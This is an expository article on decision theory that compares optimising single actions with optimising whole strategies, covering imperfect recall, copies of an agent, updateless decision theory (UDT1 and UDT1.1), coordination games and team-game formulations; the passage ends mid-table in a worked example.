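# Choosing a whole strategy or one action at a time: treating one agent's choices as the moves of cooperating agents

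## Strategies, single actions and not knowing where one is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. In the textbook case, one agent makes one choice at one moment. But people choose repeatedly and forget much of what they did before, an organisation acts through members who cannot always reach one another, and one program may run on many machines at once. Such an agent may have to act without knowing which of its decision points it is at. It can look for the best action at its current point, or it can look for the best rule for all the points where it might be and then follow that rule.

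An agent using per-action optimisation looks for the best action in its current situation and treats its other choices as given, or as something it can infer from this one. An agent using whole-strategy optimisation ranks complete rules of behaviour and takes each action from the best of them. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, early decision theorists believed that any sequence of decisions reduces to a single choice among contingency plans, but few people hold this view now. For many ordinary problems the belief is harmless, because both methods lead to the same actions.

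### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose rain has probability 0.4 and a forecast is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 7 in any weather, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Going without one has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day.

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent can tell apart, such as "take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain". Two forecasts and two actions make four strategies. A randomised strategy instead assigns a probability to each action in each situation, such as "if the forecast is rain, toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella". Each of these situations is an information set, a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. For example, an agent that has just heard a forecast of rain may be facing a wet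 day or a dry one, and both possibilities belong to the same information set. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a strategy so that it must prescribe the same action, or the same lottery over actions, at every point of an information set, since the agent could not follow an instruction that distinguished between those points.

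Whole-strategy optimisation compares the four strategies by their ex ante expected utility, which is their expected utility before any observation. Under the strategy "umbrella only if the forecast is rain", the agent takes the umbrella with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 and gets 7. With probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, both the forecast and the day are dry, and the agent gets 10. In the remaining 0.08 of cases, the agent gets wet and receives 0. The expected utility is therefore 3.08 + 4.80 = 7.88. Always taking the umbrella gives 7, never taking it gives 6, and taking it only on a dry forecast gives 5.12.

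In per-action optimisation, the agent first updates its probabilities on the forecast it has observed, so that possibilities the observation excludes no longer count. The usual rule is conditionalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines as making one's new degrees of belief equal to the old ones conditional on what one has learned. A forecast of rain raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Going without the umbrella is then worth 2.73 and taking it is worth 7, so the agent takes it. A dry forecast lowers the probability of rain to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14. Going without is then worth 8.57, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home. Together, these two decisions are the strategy that scored 7.88.

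### Why the two calculations agree

The match is no accident of the numbers. Write $y$ for the forecast, $\theta$ for the weather and $s(y)$ for the action that strategy $s$ assigns to forecast $y$. The ex ante expected utility of the strategy is

$$U(s)=\sum_y \Big[\sum_\theta p(y,\theta)\,u(s(y),\theta)\Big].$$

There is one bracket per forecast, and each bracket contains only the action taken on that forecast. These are the possible values of the two brackets:

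| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.44 × 7 = 3.08 | 0.56 × 7 = 3.92 |
| No umbrella | 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 | 0.48 × 10 = 4.80 |

A strategy picks one number from each column and adds them. The way to get the largest sum is to take the largest number in each column, and the agent can do this one column at a time, without a thought for the other. This is separability. Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes, states the general result: a decision rule is optimal ex ante if and only if its action is optimal after the fact for every signal. (A signal of probability zero is a trivial exception, since nothing the agent plans for it affects the sum.)

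The agent can choose correctly here without updating its probabilities. When the forecast is rain, updating divides both numbers in the first column by 0.44, which gives the 7 and the 2.73 of the earlier calculation. Dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. The agent therefore needs the forecast only to know which column it is in, and can then compare the undivided products. Holmstrom makes the same simplification when he drops the denominator of Bayes' rule from the agent's problem.

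Randomising doesn't help either. Tossing a coin on a forecast of rain would yield something between 1.20 and 3.08. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that, unless the agent can meet the same information set twice in one course of events, for every randomised strategy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. They credit this result to the mathematician John Isbell.

### Many choices in a row

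Most plans have more than one step, and an early choice often determines which later ones come up. Choosing one action at a time still agrees with choosing a whole strategy if the agent has perfect recall and nothing in the world reacts to anything about its strategy except the actions it actually takes. Perfect recall means that the agent never loses information it once had, including what it did. Suppose the agent must first decide whether to buy the forecast, at a cost of 0.5. It works backwards, settling the last choice first. With a forecast it can secure 7.88, so buying is worth 7.38. Without one it would take the umbrella and get 7. It therefore buys the forecast, and it would do the same if it compared all the complete plans. Under perfect recall, as Piccione and Rubinstein explain, the agent's beliefs at each information set do not depend on the choices that its earlier selves made,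 so it can work out the later decisions before the earlier ones.

They also describe the theorem behind the example as well known. With perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent, meaning that the agent never actually reaches an information set where a different strategy for the remainder would do better. A companion result, the "no single improvement" property, means it is enough to check that at each information set, supposing the agent to be there, changing that one action would not help.

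The words "supposing the agent to be there" matter because the agent's mistake can lie in a choice it never expects to face. Suppose an agent plans to carry the umbrella without buying the forecast, but would leave the umbrella at home if it did buy, whatever the forecast said. Changing only the decision to buy would leave it with 5.5 instead of 7, because it would ignore the forecast. If it bought the forecast and also took the umbrella when rain was forecast, it would get 7.38. Working backwards exposes the mistake, because the agent settles what to do with the forecast on its merits before asking whether to buy it.

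The forecast is worth buying at any price below 0.88, the difference between 7.88 and the 7 that the agent can get without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser who updates by conditionalisation will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. So in problems of this kind, the agent has no reason to worry about what it will do once it knows more.

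Before sailing, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and go home, but he foresees that he will want to stay once he hears them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the story to distinguish a naïve chooser, who assumes that he will follow any path that looks good now, from a sophisticated one, who plans around what he will later be inclined to do. Ulysses comes to want to abandon his plan because his desires change. More strangely, as Piccione and Rubinstein stress, a forgetful agent can want to abandon its plan even when its preferences stay fixed and it learns nothing it did not expect to learn.

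### Forgetting, copies and predictors

Even for an agent with steady desires, choosing a whole strategy and choosing one action at a time no longer lead to the same choices when the agent forgets, when it has copies, or when payoffs or predictors respond to what it would do elsewhere.

An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. Formally, this happens when different points in the same information set follow different experiences, where an experience is the sequence of information sets the agent has met and actions it has taken. The definition covers more than failing memory. Battigalli (1997) notes in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated two bridge partners as a single forgetful player, who knows North's cards when bidding as North and no longer knows them when bidding as South. Absentmindedness is the special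 case in which the same information set can come up more than once in a single course of events, as when a driver cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second.

An agent that forgets its earlier actions has no starting point for reasoning backward. If it does not know at the last step what it did at the first, its beliefs about where it is depend on the strategy it thinks it has been following. The best first and last actions then depend on each other, so neither can be calculated first. Each action may be the best one given the other, even though the two together give a poor result.

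Copies create a similar difficulty without any lapse of memory. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that this could happen to software when many users run the same source code in different contexts, or when another party simulates an agent beforehand to see whether it will be trustworthy. They argue that all the instances can still be regarded as one agent, but that the right model is imperfect recall because each instance lacks information that the others have. An instance's counterparts are the same agent, or exact copies of it, at other decision points. When counterparts share an information set, the strategy gives them all the same action probabilities, and expected utility no longer splits into a sum of separate terms for each choice. If two copies each independently take an action with probability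 $p$, the chance that both take it is $p^2$, so a payoff that depends on both actions can't be evaluated one choice at a time. Expected utility in these problems is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities.

Copies and forgetful agents can also be uncertain about who, where or when they are. This indexical uncertainty can remain even when an agent knows all the facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes the philosopher David Lewis's example of two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. A forecast narrows down what the world is like, but the gods already know that and lack only knowledge of their own place in it. Philosophers dispute how an agent should assign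 probabilities to its possible places in the world, most famously in the case of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes without knowing what day it is.

Decision theories also disagree about how an agent should take account of what its present choice indicates about choices elsewhere. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* separates them with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. The players cannot communicate, each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, and both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. EDT favours cooperating because a player's cooperation is good evidence that the twin cooperates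 too, but CDT favours not cooperating because the player's choice has no effect on the twin. The two rules agree in the umbrella problem, because carrying an umbrella does not cause rain and, once the agent knows the forecast, is no evidence of rain either. They differ for an absentminded agent. In Tewolde and colleagues' account, a CDT agent considering a deviation assumes that it will keep to its old strategy if the same information set comes up again, while an EDT agent assumes that it will deviate there as well. In the decision problems they study, the two rules agree when there is no absentmindedness.

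The remaining condition does not require forgetting or duplication. If someone can predict the agent, the payoff after one observation may depend on what the agent would have done after another. The bracket for $y$ then contains $s(y')$ as well as $s(y)$, and maximising each bracket over its own action need not maximise the sum. A predictor can also make planning and acting conflict in an ordinary sequence of acts. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) lists conditions under which one would expect the two to agree: the agent's basic desires do not change, it updates by conditionalisation, and it knows that it will choose rationally at every step. He then shows that when there is a reliable predictor, an agent that follows CDT can meet all these conditions and still carry out a series of acts that it knows to be worse than another available series.

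Schwarz does not count this against CDT. He argues that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like somebody else's, so evaluating whole plans credits the agent with control it does not have. Piccione and Rubinstein state a principle that can conflict with his: someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless information or preferences have changed. Both principles sound like common sense, and an agent can obey both in the umbrella problem. Nearly all everyday experience of choosing comes from problems in which the brackets are separate, so it is poor evidence for either principle over the other.

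## Choosing the whole strategy first and reading the action off it

An agent that plans ahead can compare complete strategies, but an agent that has already made an observation and has no plan needs a procedure for working out which action the best strategy assigns to its situation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) proposed one on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Readers came to call it updateless decision theory, or UDT. In February 2010 Dai described a simple game in which his formula could fail, and he published a correction. The original version is now called UDT1 and the corrected version UDT1.1.

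### A program that chooses its output

Dai models the agent as a computer program that knows its own source code. It receives an input, $X$, containing all its memories and current perceptions, and must return an output, $Y$. Every other program that calls it with input $X$ receives the same $Y$. Its choice also determines the output of any logically equivalent program, meaning one that always gives the same answers to the same inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with the agent running somewhere inside it, possibly in several places. Two exact copies given the same input must return the same output, so each can reason as though it chose for both.

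McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the proposal out formally. To specify a UDT1 agent, one has to supply:

- a sequence of programs $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, which are the possible worlds the agent cares about;
- a set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs the agent might receive and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of outputs it might return;
- for each program $P_i$, a set of execution histories, where an execution history is a complete record of what the program does when it runs;
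- a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each sequence $E=\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle$ containing one history for each program;
- a "mathematical intuition" $M$, which gives the probability $M(X,Y,E)$ that the programs would run as $E$ describes if the agent were to return $Y$ on receiving $X$.

On receiving $X$, the agent returns the output $Y$ with the highest value of

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

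where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all such sequences. For any fixed $X$ and $Y$, the probabilities $M(X,Y,E)$ add up to 1.

The utility function $U$ scores a whole sequence of histories, so how much the agent values what happens in one possible world can depend on what happens in another. Most problems need only a simpler $U$, which adds up each world's own utility weighted by that world's fixed prior probability.

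$M$ is the hard part, because what a program would do if one of its parts returned $Y$ is a mathematical question, and no agent can answer all such questions. Dai instead assumes a subroutine that supplies probabilities. He leaves open how it works, and calls maximising expected utility under this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. McAllister adds that $M$ does not need full access to the world programs' source code, as long as it yields probabilities for their histories. Those histories may include what the agent itself does on inputs other than $X$, so UDT1's $M$ has to include a forecast of that behaviour, and this forecast will cause problems for UDT1.

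### Acting well without updating

The formula does not divide by the probability of receiving $X$. It sums over every sequence in $\mathcal{E}$, including those in which the agent receives a different input. In the umbrella problem the extra terms do not affect the choice after a forecast of rain, because they add the same amount to both options, namely what the agent expects to get on dry forecasts. *Towards a New Decision Theory* similarly points out that the agent can ignore any world program that never calls it with input $X$ and does not otherwise depend on its output. The agent does not need to set that program's probability to zero and rescale the others.

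Dai's own example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so confident mistakes greatly lower its score. The agent cares about its average score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls might be drawn.

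If the input is "one ball so far, red", the agent's answer can affect its score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with a red ball. The next ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in 1,008,000. The answer with the best total score is 806,400/1,814,400, or 4/9, which is the probability a Bayesian would give with four red and five white balls left. The agent never rules out the orders that begin with white, but they contribute the same amount to the total score whatever it answers.

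So an updateless agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian whenever its output on one input doesn't affect what happens after another. When it does, the two can choose differently. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent is asked to pay after one result of a coin toss, and a predictor would have rewarded it after the other result for being willing to pay.

### From single outputs to mappings

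UDT1.1 leaves most of this machinery alone. It adds a set $I$ of input-output mappings that the agent might be implementing, where each mapping $f$ assigns an output to every input in $\mathcal{X}$. Such a mapping is a strategy without randomisation. The mathematical intuition now gives $M(f,E)$, the probability that the programs would run as $E$ describes if the agent implemented $f$. The agent finds the mapping $f^*$ with the highest value of

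$$EU(f)=\sum_{E\in\mathcal{E}} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

and, on receiving $X$, returns $f^*(X)$.

Dai's agent receives its input, sets it aside, evaluates every mapping, and then looks up its output in the best one. McAllister's agent finds $f^*$ before any input arrives, and if it remembers $f^*$, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. The order makes no difference, because the input $X$ does not appear in the sum.

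Vladimir Nesov, the forum member who devised counterfactual mugging, doubted at first that a mapping could represent every strategy. In an interactive strategy, the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent then has to respond to the new situation. Dai pointed out that the input includes the agent's entire memory, so each later stage of an interaction is a different input with its own entry in the mapping. Nesov accepted this. Including the entire memory makes the list of mappings very long, however, and if the agent's memory has no limit, the list is infinite and a brute-force search cannot get through it.

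UDT1 and UDT1.1 thus share their treatment of observations and differ in what they optimise:

| Rule | Does the agent update on its observation? | What does it optimise? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT, as usually stated | Yes | The action in the present situation |
| UDT1 | No | The output for the present input |
| UDT1.1 | No | The complete mapping |

*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, builds UDT from EDT, which conditions on both the action and the observation. Dropping the observation gives UDT1, and then replacing the action with a policy gives UDT1.1. An agent could also update on its observation and then choose the policy that looks best. None of the rules in the table works this way, but the combination is coherent, so refusing to update and choosing a policy are separate commitments.

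The word "updateless" obscures the difference between the two commitments, and Dai himself conflated them at first. He later explained that he had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs, although his formula only searched for the best output for the input at hand. He had assumed that the separate choices would together form the best function, because UDT1 takes account of logical connections between copies of the agent. He makes the same assumption in the urn example, where he suggests a shortcut that already searches over functions: the agent could generate random functions from draws to predictions and look for one with a high average score.

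In counterfactual mugging, only one output matters, so choosing the best output gives the same result as choosing the best mapping from inputs to outputs, and the only dispute is over updating. Dai's counterexample to UDT1 does not depend on updating and tests whether an agent should choose each output separately or choose the whole mapping at once.

### Two copies that must choose differently

Someone copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Both care about the total, so the best possible result is $20.

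A copy that learns its number can't use it to rule out any way the world might be, since it already knew that there would be a copy 1 and a copy 2. An agent that updates therefore does no worse here than one that doesn't, so if UDT1 fails, it must be because it chooses one output at a time.

Copy 1 must compare the consequences of choosing A and choosing B. Copy 2 runs the same program with the same preferences but on a different input, so its output may differ. Let $d$ be the probability that copy 2's choice differs from copy 1's. If copy 1 knows only that the two are similar, it has no reason to treat the letters differently, so $d$ must be the same whether it chooses A or B. Both choices then have an expected score of $20d$, which is 0 if copy 1 expects copy 2 to match it, 20 if it expects copy 2 to do the opposite, and 10 if it treats copy 2 as a fair coin. A and B tie in every case,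 and copy 2 faces the same tie. If the program settles ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing, even if each was certain that the other would do the opposite.

Similarity helps the psychological twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they do well by acting alike. But similarity alone is not enough for two similar agents to work out how to act differently.

The copies could each independently choose A with probability $p$. Their choices would then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/2. So the most they can get between them on average this way is $10, half of what was available.

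That ceiling exists only because both copies use the same $p$. A mapping can assign different outputs to the inputs 1 and 2, and there are just four mappings to compare:

| Mapping | Output of copy 1 | Output of copy 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

Each copy can calculate this table without knowing its number. Each row specifies what the twin does, so the copy doesn't have to guess. It then picks one of the two best rows and uses its number to read off its own output.

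Two rows are equally good, but the copies must settle on the same one. If copy 1 takes AB and copy 2 takes BA, both choose A and get nothing. If each tosses its own coin, they agree half the time and again get $10 on average. The tie-break must therefore be a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the copy's number, such as taking the mapping that comes first alphabetically. Both copies run the same calculation with the same rule, so both arrive at AB.

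A tie-break that lets UDT1 win Dai's game can make it lose another. Suppose a program settles ties between single outputs by choosing A on odd-numbered inputs and B on even-numbered ones. Its copies would win Dai's game but lose the opposite game, in which they get $10 each for choosing alike. A and B would again score equally because the copies are similar, and the odd-even rule would make the copies choose differently. Settling ties between single outputs alphabetically wins the matching game but loses Dai's. When the agent compares mappings instead, alphabetical order works in both games, because a mapping that loses the game is never among those tied for best.

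### Whether the copies' beliefs could do the coordinating

McAllister argued in a discussion on the forum that UDT1 could handle the game after all. Dai's formula puts few constraints on $M$, so he wrote down an $M$ that works. It assigns probability 1 to the following results, where AB again means that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B:

| | If this copy chooses A | If this copy chooses B |
|---|---|---|
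| Copy 1 | AB, worth $20 | BB, worth $0 |
| Copy 2 | AA, worth $0 | AB, worth $20 |

Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and the result is AB, as both expected. McAllister pointed out that the entries for the rejected choices make sense too. If somebody forced copy 1 to choose B, copy 2 would still choose B, and the result would indeed be BB.

Nesov called this cheating. He replied that if one can fill in $M$ freely, one can "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the right choice in any problem, and equally that some UDT1 agent makes the worst choice. He saw $M$ as a general procedure that must derive its probabilities from the world program, not a table that a designer fills in for each game. On his view, McAllister had given no reason to think that such a procedure would produce these probabilities.

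Nesov nevertheless shared some of McAllister's optimism about UDT1. He thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. Even if copy 2 would choose B when copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 might not choose A when copy 1 chooses B. An agent with limited reasoning ability might assign the two cases slightly different probabilities, and that difference could be enough to decide its choice. Dai answered that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

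A slight difference would also have to point in opposite directions for the two copies. If each concludes that the other is a little more likely to choose A than B, each does best by choosing B, and they get nothing. They succeed only if copy 1 expects B from copy 2 while copy 2 expects A from copy 1, which is the coordination that Nesov's proposal was supposed to produce.

McAllister next tried to narrow down $M$ without assuming any particular answer. He required $M$ to predict, with certainty, a single history for each choice. The prediction had to be correct for the choice the copy actually makes, and also for what would happen if only that choice were changed. He checked the cases and found that every $M$ meeting these conditions leads the copies to win the game. If both copies chose A, $M$ would correctly predict that copy 1 gets nothing from A and $20 from B, so copy 1 would have chosen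 B instead. The same reasoning excludes BB.

This result is real, but it depends heavily on the game. McAllister's conditions ensure only that each copy does the best it can given what the other does. In Dai's game, the pairs of definite choices with that property are AB and BA, and both are optimal. In other games, a pair can have that property and still be a poor local optimum, meaning that no change at a single decision point would improve it. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would work in general.

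One acceptable $M$ leads to AB and another leads to BA, and the copies fail if copy 1 has the $M$ for AB while copy 2 has the $M$ for BA. McAllister suggested that whoever builds the agent could pick between them alphabetically. But the builder would then be choosing between two mappings and installing the result in both copies, which means the builder does the search that a UDT1.1 agent does itself. Nesov's objection therefore stands. A UDT1 agent can win the game, but its success is explained by where its $M$ came from.

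Nesov agreed that the problem has a neat solution from the standpoint of the agent before it learns its number, since that earlier agent controls both copies. He did not think the solution was general enough, because two agents with no common past can face the same problem. Dai himself raised a harder case, in which two agents who are identical except in their preferences each choose C or D. They get 4 and 5 if they choose C and D respectively, 5 and 4 if they choose D and C, and nothing if they choose alike. No mapping is best for both agents, so UDT1.1 has no single quantity to maximise.

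*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a later post on LessWrong, says that choosing policies has failed to generalise to areas including game theory and uncertainty about mathematics. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't have to guess its own outputs, but it still needs $M$ to work out what each mapping would lead to. If it commits to a policy early, it has to rely on beliefs formed after little thought. The post describes logical induction as the best available theory of mathematical uncertainty, but notes that it guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at that early stage. Ideally, the early beliefs would already allow for everything that later computation might reveal, so that the policy could respond to it. According to the post, nobody has found such beliefs.

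### Choosing among equilibria or reaching new ones

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers games in which all the players have the same utility function. It claims that if they all use UDT, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone gets the highest possible expected utility. The post concludes that a player can use UDT without assuming that the others do. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because although AB is an equilibrium in Dai's game, choosing A doesn't help copy 1 if the other player has also settled on A.

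If the best mapping is always an equilibrium, UDT1.1 might select among equilibria that UDT1 could also reach, or it might reach some that UDT1 cannot. The post's author defended the second view with two games. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons, and run the same decision procedure.

In the matching game, Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing 1 and both pressing 2 are equilibria, so the agents have to select between them. The author held that UDT1 already does this because Alice and Bob receive the same input, so UDT1 can compare a world where everyone with that input presses 1 with one where everyone with it presses 2. Another participant objected that this assumes their choices are correlated in a particular way, which UDT1 has no mechanism to guarantee.

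The objection applies as soon as the inputs differ, even trivially. Suppose Alice's input includes her name and Bob's includes his. A UDT1 agent can then no longer treat their two outputs as one, and $M$ has to supply a probability $r$ that the other player presses button 1. If $r$ doesn't depend on the agent's own choice, button 1 is worth $100r$ and button 2 is worth $200(1-r)$, so the agent prefers button 1 whenever $r$ is above 2/3. Two agents who both hold such a belief will predict each other correctly and both press button 1, but they will win $100 each instead of $200.

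*Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, gives an example with the same structure. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. A UDT1 agent may take the $10, depending on its prior, whereas a UDT1.1 agent always takes the $20. In these cases UDT1.1 does select the better of two equilibria.

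In the obedience game, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which button to press, and their instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria, yet the author argued that UDT1 cannot reach it.

The argument depends on a version of UDT that uses proofs instead of probabilities. When a UDT1 agent of this kind receives an input, it looks for a provable statement of the form "if all copies with this input take this action, the utility is such-and-such". An agent told to press button 1 can't prove that if everyone told to press button 1 complies, each wins $500, because the other player may have been told to press button 2, and the statement doesn't specify what that player does. A UDT1.1 agent can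 prove that if every copy obeys whatever instruction it receives, each wins $500. It adopts that mapping and presses the button it was told to press.

The difficulty disappears when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. A player who obeys wins at least $100 whatever the other does, and a player who disobeys wins at most $100, so no $M$ can give disobedience a higher expected payoff. The two are equal only if $M$ assigns probability 1 to the other player disobeying if this one obeys, and to the other obeying if this one disobeys. The obedience game therefore separates UDT1.1 from a UDT1 that must prove an exact payoff, but not from the formula that Dai wrote down. The author conceded that the difference between the two versions may become unclear once probabilities replace proofs, and that one could only tell by formalising mathematical intuition.

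The author also proposed changing Dai's game to remove the tie by making both copies prefer AB to BA. Suppose AB pays $22 in total and BA still pays $20. The proof-based UDT1 remains stuck, since copy 1 cannot prove what choosing A would pay without knowing what copy 2 does. A UDT1 agent that uses probabilities may or may not succeed. If each copy thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, copy 1 expects $11 from A and $10 from B, copy 2 expects $11 from B and $10 from A, and they reach AB. But if each is certain that the other will match it, both outputs are worth nothing and the tie returns. A UDT1.1 agent reaches AB in either case, because it chooses among four mappings that each specify what both copies do.

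## One agent's choices as a team game with a shared payoff

In the matching game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and win the same prize. The calculations would be the same if they were one forgetful person acting on two different days. Game theorists also use this similarity in reverse, treating each of a single agent's information sets as a separate player and analysing the agent's choices as they would a group's. These players form a team because they all want the same thing.

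### Building the game

The construction has three steps. It works as it stands when the agent reaches each information set at most once in a single course of events, but needs further assumptions to handle repeated visits, like those of the absent-minded driver.

1. List the agent's information sets.
2. Assign a separate player to each one. The player can choose any action available there, or any lottery over those actions.
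3. Give every player the same payoff, which is the ex ante expected utility of the complete strategy that their choices form together.

The umbrella problem becomes a game between a player who acts on a forecast of rain and a player who acts on a forecast of dry weather. Both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Dry forecast: umbrella | Dry forecast: no umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast: umbrella | 7.00 | 7.88 |
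| Rain forecast: no umbrella | 5.12 | 6.00 |

The payoff is separable, so the rain-forecast player adds 1.88 by taking the umbrella and the dry-forecast player adds 0.88 by leaving it at home, whatever the other does. The team game becomes useful when the value of one player's action depends on what another player does.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced this construction in 1953 as the "agent form" of a game. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) connects it with several later ideas. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz treated a person at different times as a series of selves. In 1957 Isbell interpreted a forgetful player as an organisation whose agents share a preference but cannot communicate or coordinate. Piccione and Rubinstein later adapted the multiselves approach to imperfect recall. Control theorists use a similar model, which *Convex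 Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) attributes to Hans Witsenhausen. In his model each decision maker acts only once, so even a person with a perfect memory counts as a new decision maker at every action.

A multiselves equilibrium is a strategy in which the agent's choice at each information set is optimal, given its choices at the others. Without repeated visits to an information set, this is a Nash equilibrium of the team game. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the concept by reasoning that an agent at one information set has no influence over what it chooses at the others.

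They also distinguish two measures of what a player gains by changing its action. The ex ante measure is the change in the whole strategy's expected utility. The "de se" measure counts only what the agent can expect from its present situation onwards. If the agent reaches the information set with positive probability, the ex ante gain is the de se gain multiplied by that probability, so both measures rank its actions in the same order. If the agent never reaches the information set, the ex ante gain is zero for every action.

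This matters even for an agent with perfect recall. In the earlier example, the agent carries the umbrella without buying the forecast, but would leave the umbrella at home if it did buy, whatever the forecast said. This plan is worth 7, while the best plan is worth 7.38, but the 7-point plan is still a multiselves equilibrium by the ex ante measure. The player who decides whether to buy would reduce the payoff to 5.5 by buying, since never taking the umbrella is worth 6 and the forecast costs 0.5. The players who would act on the forecast can't affect the payoff because they never get to act. The de se measure detects their mistake, but it requires the agent to have beliefs about situations it is certain not to reach. Tewolde and colleagues prefer the ex ante measure for AI systems and teams, arguing that such agents should judge an action by its effect on overall expected utility.

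### A best strategy is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be a poor strategy

A strategy with the highest ex ante expected utility is an equilibrium. If any one player changes its action while the others keep theirs, the result is another complete strategy, which cannot have higher expected utility, so the player gains nothing by changing.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this observation to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner and call it obvious. The observation depends on the shared payoff, since mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has a separate payoff.

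An equilibrium is not always the best strategy, as Tewolde and colleagues show with a small example. An agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and then chooses left or right again. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and nothing if its choices differ. Going right twice is the best strategy, but going left twice is also an equilibrium. At the second choice, an agent that assumes it went left gets 1 by going left again and nothing by going right. The payoffs are the same at the first choice for an agent that expects to go left later.

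If we replace the payoff of 2 with any larger number $\lambda$, going left twice still yields 1 and remains an equilibrium. An agent's payoff in a multiselves equilibrium can therefore be arbitrarily far below that of the best strategy.

A larger prize makes the poor equilibrium more sensitive to doubt. If the agent thinks that it goes left at the other information set with probability $r$, left is worth $r$ and right is worth $\lambda(1-r)$. It prefers left only if $r$ is above $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$, which is 2/3 when $\lambda=2$ and 99% when $\lambda=99$. But an equilibrium assumes that the agent knows its own strategy, so it has no doubt about what it does at the other information set. An agent that has always gone left may also have strong evidence that it will do so again.

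### When improving one choice at a time is enough

Economists developed a theory of such groups in the 1950s to study organisations. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. He places team theory between individual decision theory and game theory.

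Team theorists call a set of decision rules "team-optimal" if no other set does better, and "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve the result by changing only its own rule. Yüksel and Saldi note that person-by-person optimality is another name for Nash equilibrium. It is weaker than team optimality, as the left-left equilibrium shows, but for some payoffs any set that meets it is also team-optimal.

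Suppose two members of a team choose the numbers $x$ and $y$, and both receive

$$-(x-1)^2-(y-3)^2-(x-y)^2.$$

The first term rewards an $x$ close to 1, the second rewards a $y$ close to 3, and the third penalises any gap between them. If the first member takes $y$ as given, its best choice is $x=(1+y)/2$. If the second takes $x$ as given, its best choice is $y=(3+x)/2$. Let them start at their separate ideals and take turns to improve:

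| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| First member adjusts | 2 | 3 | −2 |
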